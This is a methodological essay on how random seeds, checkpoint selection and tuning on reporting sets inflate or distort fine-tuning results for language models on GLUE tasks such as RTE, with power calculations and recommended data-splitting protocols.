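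Some published improvements to fine-tuning were partial fixes for a flaw in the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues retested several techniques meant to stabilise fine-tuning, and most of them helped less once the optimiser was corrected. Two forms of weight decay, which holds the weights close to zero or to their pretrained values, no longer helped noticeably. A team should therefore measure how its baseline's scores vary across seeds first, and if the scores form two peaks, repair the baseline before comparing anything with it.

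### Newer models, and seed 42

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, brought the measurement to thirteen tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Their title refers to large language models, but they tested only RoBERTa-large, which dates from 2019. They trained it with five seeds per task and used the dev set both for validation and for the final scores. Besides accuracy, they recorded how often two seeds give the same answer to the same example, so it is possible to check how much of the spread comes from individual answers flipping. The last column applies the private-noise formula from earlier, √(d/(2n)), where d is the share of examples on which two models differ. (QQP asks whether two questions mean the same.)

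| GLUE task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, five seeds | Two seeds disagree on | Expected from disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 92.0 | 0.07 | 4.0% | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 94.5 | 0.16 | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| SST-2 | 95.7 | 0.71 | 1.9% | 0.33 |
| MRPC | 90.3 | 0.93 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| RTE | 84.0 | 0.47 | 7.2% | 1.14 |

On QQP, QNLI and MRPC, the spread across seeds is almost exactly what five equally good models would show if they differed only in which examples they got right. If that is what happened, the best seed's lead on those tasks would mostly disappear on new examples. The spread doesn't match this pattern on CoLA, which had a standard deviation of 0.64, or on STS-B, which scores how similar two sentences are and had a standard deviation of 0.30, but five runs are too few to conclude much from the mismatch.

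(One of the study's figures must be an error. Zhou and colleagues report that two seeds both answer correctly on only 52% of MRPC examples. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and agree on 92% of a two-label task must both be right on about 86%.)

Scores vary much more between seeds on the SuperGLUE tasks. The standard deviations are 0.24 on BoolQ, 1.1 on CB, 2.8 on WiC, 12.2 on MultiRC, 12.8 on COPA and 18.2 on RTE. RTE is also in GLUE, where its standard deviation was 0.47 and Zhou and colleagues used half the learning rate. On the SuperGLUE version, three runs near 83% and two near 50% would give almost exactly the average and spread they report, which looks like the same optimisation failure again.

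Many programmers use 42 as their default seed, and some believe it works better than other seeds. Zhou and colleagues found no seed that was best across tasks. To match RoBERTa's published scores, they used seed 42 on four tasks, 52 on four, 72 on four and 62 on one. Their finding is consistent with the lucky initialisation that Dodge and colleagues found, which was a particular set of starting weights shared by four classifiers of identical shape. The same seed number produces different weights in another program or model.

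Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result, because GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning compressed models, this variation made three runs with the same seed spread about as widely (0.24 points) as six runs with different seeds (0.25 points).

The spread also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts and reports run-to-run standard deviations that differ fivefold. A team therefore can't assume that a published spread applies to its own runs, even on the same task. Scores other than accuracy also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

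### What more seeds cannot average out

Besides the seed, the score depends on which examples are chosen for evaluation and how the labelled examples are split between training and evaluation. Averaging over more seeds reduces only the seed noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, reports standard deviations below half a point for one model run with three seeds. It warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, since every run answered the same questions.

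*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) calculated how large a gain must be to be detected reliably on GLUE's hidden test sets. Against the best models of the time, a comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.62 points on MRPC, 1.23 on RTE and 1.02 on SST-2. The gains that papers claimed averaged only 0.63 points on MRPC and 0.57 on SST-2. RTE's dev set is one-eleventh the size of its test set, so the smallest detectable gain there would be about 3.3 times larger, or roughly 4 points. Running more seeds makes smaller gains detectable only to the extent that the two methods' disagreements change from run to run.

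Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of noise separately on five test cases, including BERT on RTE and SST-2. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. To vary the data, they sampled each training set with replacement from the available examples and scored the model on the examples left over, so the training and evaluation examples both changed. This produced the most variance. Initialisation generally produced less than half as much, and data order produced about as much as initialisation. The variance from the data was close to what the size of the evaluation set alone predicts, so most of it probably comes from having few examples to score on.

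They also explain why rerunning with new seeds stops helping. If each run has variance σ², and runs that share the same fixed data and settings have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second grows towards ρσ². On RTE, averaging any number of runs that differed only in initialisation was never more precise than averaging two runs that each redid everything, including the hyperparameter search. Redoing everything a hundred times took 1,070 hours, but varying everything except the hyperparameter search took 21 hours and was far more precise than varying initialisation alone. So a team that retrains its head ten times should also redraw the data split each time if it can.

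### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether a new head beats the old one on average, on a fixed set of evaluation examples. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ the true gain. They want an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% *power*), and they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. Each head then needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

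runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy. With σ = 2.4 points, a little less than the RTE spread after the optimiser fix, a 1-point gain takes 2 × (2.8 × 2.4)² ≈ 90 runs per head. A 3-point gain takes about 10.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | Runs per method for a 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain |
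|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (RTE, best recipe of 2020) | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| 2.4 | 90 | 23 | 10 |
| 4.4 (Greek fine-tuning) | 304 | 76 | 34 |
| 6.9 (RTE, uncorrected optimiser) | 747 | 187 | 83 |

Results below about ten are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. The last row is only a rough guide because the formula assumes bell-shaped scores. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) work through the same calculation for reinforcement learning and show that departures from such assumptions can make the estimated error rates wrong.

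The team has to estimate σ first, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 2.4, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.4, and detecting a 1-point gain could take anywhere from about 43 to 300 runs. Three runs leave a much wider range, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their estimate of 4.4 is compatible with true values from 2.3 to 27.7. In *AQLoRA*, one method looked significantly less reproducible than another after three seeds each, but the difference disappeared with a fourth seed.

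If the two methods have different spreads, 2σ² in the formula becomes the sum of their variances. Using the same seeds for both methods doesn't usually reduce the number of runs needed, because a seed that gives one method a high score doesn't tend to give the other a high score. In the comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, pairing the results by their fifteen shared seeds made the uncertainty slightly larger.

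Most teams don't have the compute for 90 runs per head, let alone for twenty heads. They can still report that their experiment could detect only gains of three points or more. Even 90 runs per head would establish the gain only for these 277 sentence pairs. If the two heads disagree on 5% of the pairs regardless of seed, the choice of pairs alone adds a standard error of 1.3 points to the difference.

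### When to pick the best seed

If the team needs one model to put into use, it is reasonable to train several with different seeds, keep the one with the highest score on the selection set, and measure it on examples that played no part in the choice. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, lists this among the safe uses of seeds, along with combining several seeds' models into an ensemble and measuring how sensitive a model is to the seed. Zhang and colleagues simulated the procedure by drawing repeatedly from 50 trained models, choosing the best on one half of the dev set and scoring it on the other. As the number of seeds grew, the chosen model's validation score kept rising, but its test score eventually fell. They recommend five to ten seeds.

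Comparing methods by their best seeds is misleading because the highest score depends on how many seeds the team tried and how unstable the method is. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments on RTE with 25 seeds, an earlier stabilising technique called Mixout averaged 65.3, with a standard deviation of 7.9 and a best run of 74.4. Their own recipe averaged 67.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7 and a best run of 71.1. Mixout's best run was more than three points higher, but someone who trains once with each method should expect a better score from their recipe. BERT's win over RoBERTa on MRPC is also misleading because it comes from comparing the best of 625 BERT runs with the median of five RoBERTa runs.

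Bethard disagrees in part, and lists comparing two methods by varying only the seed as a *risky* use of seeds, because seeds cover only a small part of what a method can do. He recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter to compare the best possible models, and varying all the hyperparameters to compare methods in general. The second recommendation is sound and agrees with what Bouthillier and colleagues measured. The first works for comparing finished models, provided that both sides get the same number of seeds and a fresh reporting set. But a good learning rate will probably still be good when somebody retrains the model on slightly different data, and there is no reason to expect that of a good seed.

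In Bethard's sample of 85 language-processing papers that mention random seeds, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed, and another 24 used a single fixed seed. Even if no team picks its best seed, fixed seeds can amount to a search when many teams work on similar methods and only the lucky ones publish. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) raises this possibility for computer vision, after scanning 10,000 seeds and finding a gap of almost two points of accuracy between the best and the worst.

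## What happens when one set both selects and reports

The bell-curve arithmetic suggests that the team's 80.1% is a few points too high, but this estimate depends on assumptions about how alike the candidates are. The inflation can be measured without those assumptions by running a search, choosing the winner once on the reporting examples and once on other examples, and comparing the two scores. Chen and colleagues and Fregonara and colleagues both did this on RTE, and their measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. Chen and colleagues concluded that test-tuning makes published comparisons unreliable, while Fregonara and colleagues concluded that the inflation is mild and that rankings barely change.

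### Choosing the checkpoint on the reporting examples

Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a mid-sized language model, with full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, BitFit and prefix tuning. Prefix tuning keeps the model frozen and trains a few extra vectors that go into every layer. The researchers split RTE's 277 dev pairs into two halves and always reported accuracy on the same half. Each run lasted up to 50 epochs and stopped after ten epochs without improvement. They varied which half they used to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. The figures below are averages over 20 runs.

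| Method | Other half chooses | Reporting half chooses | Inflation | Inflation with loss instead of accuracy as the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.28 | 79.62 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Adapters | 76.55 | 78.42 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| LoRA | 75.11 | 77.70 | 2.59 | 0.72 |
| BitFit | 66.76 | 68.20 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.84 | 67.19 | 9.35 | 8.64 |

The reuse raised some methods' scores much more than others', which changed the gaps between them. Full fine-tuning's lead over adapters shrank from 2.7 points to 1.2, and its lead over LoRA from 4.2 to 1.9. BitFit's lead over prefix tuning fell from 8.9 points to 1.0.

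If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, prefix tuning's gain is more than three standard errors, LoRA's is about two, and the others are within the noise. So prefix tuning clearly gains more than full fine-tuning, but the evidence that LoRA and adapters do is only suggestive. The order of the five methods stayed the same when accuracy was the criterion. When loss was the criterion, adapters and LoRA swapped places, but they were 0.1 points apart before the swap and 0.4 after, and neither gap is meaningful on 138 pairs.

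Luck alone should explain only part of prefix tuning's nine-point gap. A model that is right 58% of the time has a standard error of 4.2 points on 138 pairs, and the best of fifty unrelated models like that would score about 9.4 points too high. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so picking the best of them should inflate the score by less. The spread between runs also rose from 4.9 points to 11.4, which suggests that some runs learned the task only when the reporting half was used to decide how long they trained. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints on a slice of the training data instead, and prefix tuning scored 57.4 on the whole dev set, so the lower figure is more credible.

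How much a method's score varies between seeds doesn't predict its inflation very well. BitFit had the widest spread of the five methods, about 13 points, but its score was inflated by only 1.4 points. The candidates here are checkpoints, so inflation depends on how much the score varies within a run.

These are 2022 methods on a 2019 model. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test on 75 fine-tuning runs of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with up to 14 billion weights, mostly on mathematics problems. Each run saved 10 to 31 checkpoints, and the best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points. They split the evaluation questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits.

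The best checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. So nearly all of the apparent benefit came from choosing and scoring the checkpoint on the same questions, even though the halves had between 250 and 2,000 questions. Choosing on roughly 300 separate validation examples gave an average gain of 0.01 points over the last checkpoint. A team that reports its own method at its best checkpoint and the baseline at its last one could therefore report a one-point improvement even if the two methods were identical.

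### Twelve tasks under a clean protocol

After the RTE experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the five methods again on twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. This time they held out a tenth of each training set to choose checkpoints and kept the official dev set for reporting. They ran each method 20 times (10 on the large tasks).

| Method | 3 tasks with under 1,000 training examples | 5 tasks with 1,000–10,000 | 4 tasks with over 10,000 | All 12 |
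|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.7 | 79.8 | 91.3 | 79.4 |
| Adapters | 69.0 | 79.4 | 90.7 | 80.6 |
| LoRA | 70.6 | 77.9 | 90.6 | 80.3 |
| BitFit | 67.1 | 79.0 | 90.1 | 79.7 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.5 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 74.7 |

Papers had presented PEFT methods as equal to or better than full fine-tuning. Adapters, LoRA and BitFit still appear to match or beat it on the twelve-task average, but their whole advantage comes from the three smallest tasks. On the other nine, full fine-tuning beats adapters by about half a point. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when training on subsets of the larger tasks: adapters were 1.6 points ahead with 500 training examples, 0.6 behind with 5,000 and 1.0 behind with 50,000.

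Prefix tuning came out worst. Earlier papers had reported that it competes with full fine-tuning, usually based on a single run or the best of several. In the new experiment, its best runs came close to those of full fine-tuning on most tasks, but its average was 4.7 points lower.

It would be wrong to credit all of this to the clean split. The twelve-task experiment has no test-tuned arm, so only the RTE experiment isolates the effect of reuse, and averaging over 20 seeds probably accounts for much of the change in prefix tuning's standing. (There is also an oddity in the large tasks. Full fine-tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA all score exactly 94.15 on SST-2 with no variation over ten runs, which is hard to believe of thirty separately trained models.)

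The RTE results show how much factors other than test-tuning can change a comparison. With loss as the stopping criterion and no test-tuning, full fine-tuning beat adapters by 3.8 points in the half-split experiment but trailed them by 0.1 in the twelve-task experiment, which used different evaluation pairs and a slightly smaller training set. The gap changed by almost four points between the two experiments, whereas test-tuning had changed it by 1.2.

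### Choosing whole configurations

Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when people tune ordinary hyperparameters on the test set. One repeat of their experiment went as follows:

1. Pool a task's labelled examples, and draw a training set from the pool at random with replacement. Split the examples that never came up into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Draw 30 configurations at random. On the GLUE tasks, a configuration consisted of a learning rate, a weight decay, a warm-up length, a number of epochs between 2 and 10, and a seed.
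3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on both sets.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The inflation is the difference between their *test* scores.

They did this 30 times for each of eight models on each of five tasks, training 36,000 models in about 8,000 GPU-hours. On RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the eight were pretrained language models such as BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and the researchers trained all the weights. The two image tasks were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and MNIST-1D, a simplified digit-recognition task.

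The inflation can't be negative, because the test-chosen model has the highest test score of the 30. The validation and test sets are the same size, so choosing on either finds equally good models on average, and the average inflation is entirely optimism caused by luck on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by scoring the chosen models on a separately collected set of 2,000 similar images, where the validation-chosen models averaged 86.16% and the test-chosen ones 86.12%.

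| Task | Test examples | Inflation, range over eight models | Run-to-run standard deviation (data, configurations and seeds all vary) | Pairs of models, out of 28, that swap within one repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 2.5 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.6 |
| CoLA (accuracy) | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | 2.1 |
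| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.0 |

The RTE figures are close to what the bell curve predicts. For thirty equally good candidates that differ on 10% of the examples, the formula gives 2.0 points on 509 examples, and the eight models averaged 1.8. Fregonara and colleagues estimated that the seed accounted for about a fifth of the inflation on the GLUE tasks, less than the learning rate did.

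RTE's official dev set has only 277 pairs. By the same arithmetic, this search would inflate scores there by at least a third more, or roughly 1.7 to 3.8 points, so the published range is a low estimate for people who tune on the official split.

Fregonara and colleagues call the effect small because the average inflation is less than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task. That is a fair way to describe a single score, which could easily have been two points higher or lower anyway. It is less reassuring for an average over many runs, because averaging reduces the noise, which lowers scores as often as it raises them, but not the inflation, which always raises them. With 30 repeats, the standard error of a model's average RTE score is about 0.4 points, and the typical inflation is more than four times that.

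### What happened to the rankings

Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight models by their average scores over the 30 repeats, once with tuning on the validation set and once with tuning on the test set. The two rankings were identical on RTE and both image tasks. MobileBERT and ELECTRA-small swapped places on MRPC, as did XLNet and DistilBERT on CoLA. The MRPC pair had been 0.30 points apart and the CoLA pair 0.14, so neither original order meant much. The top model was the same in both rankings on every dataset.

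Tuning on the test set slightly narrowed the gap between the weakest and strongest models on RTE, from 14.6 points to 13.0. DistilBERT, the weakest, gained 2.8 points, while RoBERTa, the strongest, gained 1.3.

The result is very different when a single test-tuned model competes with validation-tuned rivals. In that comparison, 14 of the 24 combinations of language model and GLUE task moved up the ranking. Only 21 could have risen, because the top model on each task was already first. BERT, for example, went from fifth to third on RTE because its test-tuned score of 69.6 beats the validation-tuned scores of XLNet (68.5) and ALBERT (68.4). Fregonara and colleagues call this comparison unfair by construction, and they ran it to show that their setup could detect rank changes.

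It is probably common for a team to try, say, twenty heads on the dev set and copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. The team has then tuned its own method on the data it reports on, and it often can't tell how hard the earlier researchers searched.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Part of the disagreement comes from what each search could choose from. Chen and colleagues chose among the checkpoints of a single run. Some of their methods sometimes fail to learn RTE at all, and those failed runs stayed in the average. Fregonara and colleagues chose the best of 30 finished, fully fine-tuned models, so a configuration that failed to train was not selected. Excluding failed runs makes the inflation more similar across models, so it mostly cancels out in a ranking.

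Chen and colleagues also had about 138 reporting examples against 509, which by itself nearly doubles the luck in a score.

The size of the gaps matters at least as much. Fregonara and colleagues compared architectures that differ by up to 14 points on RTE, and inflation that varies by about a point can't reorder architectures that far apart. The gaps are much smaller in the PEFT comparisons that Chen and colleagues worried about, where four of the five methods are within 1.2 points of each other on the twelve-task average. Chen and colleagues did find large gaps on RTE, and there the order also stayed the same when the methods were tuned on the test set.

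### Whether a one-point gain survives

Most papers claim small improvements, so whether rankings survive test-set tuning matters most for models with similar scores. Fregonara and colleagues' published averages for the three GLUE tasks allow a rough check. Comparing eight models on each task gives 84 pairs, 15 of which are less than one point apart when tuned on the validation set. When both models were tuned on the test set instead, two of those 15 pairs swapped order and none of the other 69 did. The 15 gaps changed by 0.2 points on average and by 0.5 at most.

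That is fairly reassuring for a one-point gain, but these are averages over 30 complete searches, each with its own data split. A paper normally has one search on one dev set. Within a single repeat, tuning on test instead of validation data changed the order of 2.5 of the 28 pairs on average on RTE and 3.6 on MRPC. Most of the pairs are several points apart, so the close ones must account for a large share of the swaps. Even without any test-tuning, the order of 5.2 pairs on RTE and 7.2 on MRPC differed between two repeats on average. So one search tuned on validation data is not enough to establish a one-point lead, and one tuned on test data is worse.

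The experiment also gave every model 30 configurations, but authors rarely tune a baseline that thoroughly. By the earlier bell-curve table, the best of 30 configurations on RTE's dev set scores about 2.7 points too high, and the best of five about 1.6. If a team searches 30 configurations for its own method and five for the baseline, its method will appear more than a point better with no real improvement. For comparison, Card and colleagues found that the gains papers claimed on MRPC and SST-2 averaged about 0.6 points.

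Searching equally hard for both methods doesn't solve the problem if one is much less stable than the other, as prefix tuning was. So the claim that rankings survive doesn't apply to a claimed one-point gain on a dev set of this size, unless the authors searched equally hard for both methods and repeated the whole procedure many times.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Other researchers have asked the same question about whole fields, where thousands of people tune on one test set for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and scored a wide range of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

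Later models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If years of tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most chances to adapt to the old images. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues think the drop occurred because the new images are slightly harder. They built three new ImageNet sets, all with correct labels, that differed only in how readily human annotators had matched the pictures to their classes, and average accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

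The order of the models stayed almost the same on the new images. The exceptions were, as one would expect, among models with similar accuracy. The top ImageNet model, at 82.9%, fell to third place, and the fourth, at 82.5%, rose to first. To one decimal place, both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Recht and colleagues also note that their design can't rule out that test-tuning inflated all models by about the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues found such a nearly uniform shift on CIFAR-10, of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. But they measured a search of 30 configurations, and a whole field tries far more.

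The closest case to GLUE is SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote a new test set in the original style and ran more than 100 submitted models on it. Scores on the new and original test sets differed by 1.5 points on average, and later models did not lose more than earlier ones. Scores on SQuAD's dev set also closely matched the hidden test scores for all but three models, even though its answers are public and researchers use it heavily for model selection. However, that dev set has 10,570 questions, 38 times as many as RTE's.

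On Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, contestants see their score on one part of the test data (the public set) during the contest, and the organisers decide the winner on another part (the private set). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting. Of the 34 contests that used accuracy, five had unusually large differences. One had split its data improperly, three had a public or private set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. The dev sets of RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2 are all smaller than that.

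They deliberately did not study changes in rank, because noise alone reorders contestants with nearly equal scores. Among the top tenth of submissions in the largest contests, public and private accuracy sometimes differed by about a point. They reasonably call this difference small, though it is about the size of the gain a typical fine-tuning paper reports. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of the same website, also found that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variance.

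### If everyone does it

The strongest defence of test-tuning is that benchmarks exist to rank methods. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that model rankings carry over to new datasets surprisingly well, while accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar ones. Researchers trained the main ImageNet architectures from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that has little in common with ImageNet except size, and got the same ranking. If only the order matters, test-tuning does no harm when it raises every method's score equally.

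Fregonara and colleagues also argue that because much published work already reports scores tuned on the test set, a newcomer who tunes on validation data will look worse than an equally good competitor and may struggle to publish. They suggest that the newcomer can reasonably tune on the test set too, provided the paper says so openly.

This defence works for a table in which one team tuned every method on the same examples with the same effort. It works much less well for the newcomer they have in mind, who compares against a number from someone else's paper. That number came from a search of unknown size, and disclosing one's own tuning on the test set does not make the two searches equal. The defence also doesn't help anyone who needs to know how often the model will be wrong in use.

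Fregonara and colleagues used random search, in which no configuration depends on earlier scores, and they expect that Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning could overfit more. They didn't test the larger GLUE tasks. They say they don't want to normalise test-tuning. In a master's thesis that covered only the image tasks, Fregonara concluded that consistent test-tuning "does not invalidate benchmarks". After adding GLUE tasks, Fregonara and colleagues wrote that it "may not" invalidate them.

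The newcomer can instead tune both methods on validation data and report both on examples that neither search used. This takes more compute than copying a published score, but it doesn't mean settling for a worse model. In the CIFAR-10 check, the models chosen on validation data did just as well on new images as those chosen on the test set.

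## Dividing the data and running the search

A fair comparison needs labelled examples that played no part in the search. On a task as small as RTE these are scarce, since every sentence pair a team keeps for reporting is one it can't use for training or for choosing a configuration. The team from the earlier example has 2,490 labelled training pairs and 277 dev pairs. To find out whether any of its twenty heads beats a plain baseline, it could work in this order:

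1. Write down the twenty heads, the learning rates to try with each, the number of epochs and the rule that decides the winner. If checkpoints compete too, they count towards the search budget.
2. Set the reporting set aside before the first training run, and store its labels where the training scripts can't read them. Pairs that share a sentence belong on the same side of the split.
3. Train every candidate and score all of them on the same selection examples. Keep a log of every run, including the failed ones.
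4. Freeze the winner. After this, nobody changes the configuration, the code or the data cleaning.
5. Retrain the frozen configuration several times with new seeds, and do the same for the baseline.
6. Score all of these runs on the reporting set in one sitting, and publish the average and the spread.

Step 5 matters even though the winning model already exists, because that model's seed probably helped it win, and the paper's claim is about the head rather than one trained model.

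After step 6, if the new head has done worse than the baseline, the team will be tempted to adjust something and score again. It can do that, but the 277 pairs then become a selection set, and the team will need other examples to get an unbiased score.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, followed the last three steps almost exactly. Language-model agents searched for better ways to predict the properties of drug molecules. The researchers then froze each chosen configuration, retrained it from scratch and scored it once on held-out molecules. Because they retrained on the same data as during the search, retraining should reproduce the earlier validation score, and a mismatch would show that they had frozen the wrong configuration.

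The alternative is to retrain on the training and selection data together, as *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) does for some of the models in its benchmark of biomedical datasets. On RTE this would give the final model about 250 more pairs, but it would leave no examples for early stopping, so the team would have to take the number of epochs from the search.

A search that can add outside training data also needs to check that data for test examples. Ning and colleagues reject any outside file that contains more than 5% of a task's test molecules. Their filter rejected three files that contained between 64% and 89% of the test molecules.

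### Selecting on 249 pairs

The simplest way to get two sets is to hold out a tenth of the training data for selection and report results on the official dev set. Chen and colleagues did this on their twelve tasks. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022) did the same in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, which compared ten ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on seven small tasks, with ten seeds each.

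A tenth of RTE's training set is 249 pairs. For a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy measured on that many pairs has a standard error of 2.9 points. Comparing two heads on the same pairs is more precise, but still too noisy to detect small differences reliably. If one head is truly a point better and the two give different answers on 10% of the pairs, the measured gap has a standard error of 2.0 points, and the worse head scores higher about three times in ten.

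So the split keeps the published score from being inflated, but the team will often pick the wrong head. Under the earlier assumptions (twenty heads whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.34 points, any two of which differ on 10% of the pairs), the chosen head is on average 0.8 points less accurate than the best one, which is most of the gain that a typical fine-tuning paper claims.

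Holding out 20% lowers the average loss to 0.5 points, but every candidate then trains on 249 fewer pairs. In five-fold cross-validation, the team divides the 2,490 training pairs into five parts and trains each head five times, leaving out a different part each time and scoring the head on that part. Every training pair then counts towards the selection score, and the average loss falls to about 0.1 points, but the search takes five times as many training runs. The team should train for a fixed number of epochs, because early stopping on the left-out part would tune each model to the examples used to score it.

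Even with a clean split, the results can depend on which examples are in the training set. Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten different training sets, each made by removing a random tenth of the examples. Mixout had originally come first on RTE with an average of 77.6, ahead of LoRA with 77.0. In the repeat, LoRA came first with 76.5 and Mixout fell to sixth with 74.5. Both rankings used ten runs per method and the same 277 dev pairs. Leaving out a different random tenth of the training examples at each final retraining averages over this variation and takes no extra compute.

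The table compares five ways of getting the two sets for RTE, assuming twenty candidates and one run per candidate during the search. The loss column uses the same assumptions as before and ignores runs that fail to train. The run counts include ten final retrainings, except for nested cross-validation, which retrains once per outer fold.

| Method | Pairs used to select | Pairs used to report | Standard error of the reported accuracy | Accuracy lost by picking the wrong head | Training runs |
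|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out 10% of training data, report on dev set | 249 | 277 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Five-fold cross-validation on training data, report on dev set | 2,490 | 277 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 110 |
| Nested cross-validation on all labelled data | about 2,214 | 2,767 | about 0.9 | 0.1 | 505 |
| Select on dev set, report from the GLUE server | 277 | 3,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 30 |
| Search on other tasks, report on RTE's dev set | none from RTE | 277 | 2.8 | depends on the tasks | 20 per search task, plus 10 |

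Cross-validating the selection is the best use of extra compute if the team has to report on the dev set. It does not reduce the 2.8-point uncertainty in the fourth column, which comes from having only 277 pairs to report on.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation deals with both shortages by letting every labelled pair take a turn in the reporting set. It is the remedy that Varma and Simon tested on datasets with nothing to learn. On RTE it would go like this:

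1. Pool the 2,767 labelled pairs and divide them into five outer folds of about 553.
2. Set one outer fold aside. On the other four, run the whole search, with its own five-fold cross-validation inside, and pick a head.
3. Retrain that head on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other four outer folds, starting the search from nothing every time.
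5. Average the five scores.

Each search trains 100 models (20 heads × 5 inner folds), and the retraining adds one, so five outer folds take 5 × 101 = 505 runs. Using a single held-out part instead of inner cross-validation would reduce the total to 105. Neither figure includes the baseline, which needs the same procedure if the team tunes it.

The five searches may pick different heads, so the average score measures the whole procedure of searching among these twenty heads and training the winner, rather than any single head. That makes it the right number to support a claim that a search method works, but it is less suited to recommending one architecture. If the five searches disagree, the paper probably shouldn't recommend one. To get a model to use, the team runs the search a sixth time on all the data.

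The standard error of 0.9 points in the table is also somewhat too small. Any two of the five final models share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. There is no unbiased way to estimate the variance of a cross-validated score from a single round of cross-validation.

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues use this method mainly for small datasets. Their benchmark compares 23 models on 94 datasets of medical and biological measurements, testing the default configuration and up to 100 others for each model. Datasets with 500 examples or fewer get five outer folds by default, with a separate search of up to two hours in each. Most larger datasets get a single split into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. The main benchmark took 5,334 hours of computing, 95% of it for tuning and retraining the chosen models. By their rule, RTE would get a single split. I expect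 most fine-tuning teams would also choose one, because searching 101 configurations in each of five folds takes 505 runs per method.

### The GLUE server, or other tasks

A team that selects on the dev set can still report a score that selection hasn't inflated by uploading its test-set predictions to the GLUE server, as Devlin and colleagues did for BERT. RTE's hidden test set has 3,000 pairs, so a score on it is more than three times as precise as one on the dev set. If two models differ on 10% of the pairs, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.6 points on the test set and 1.9 on the dev set.

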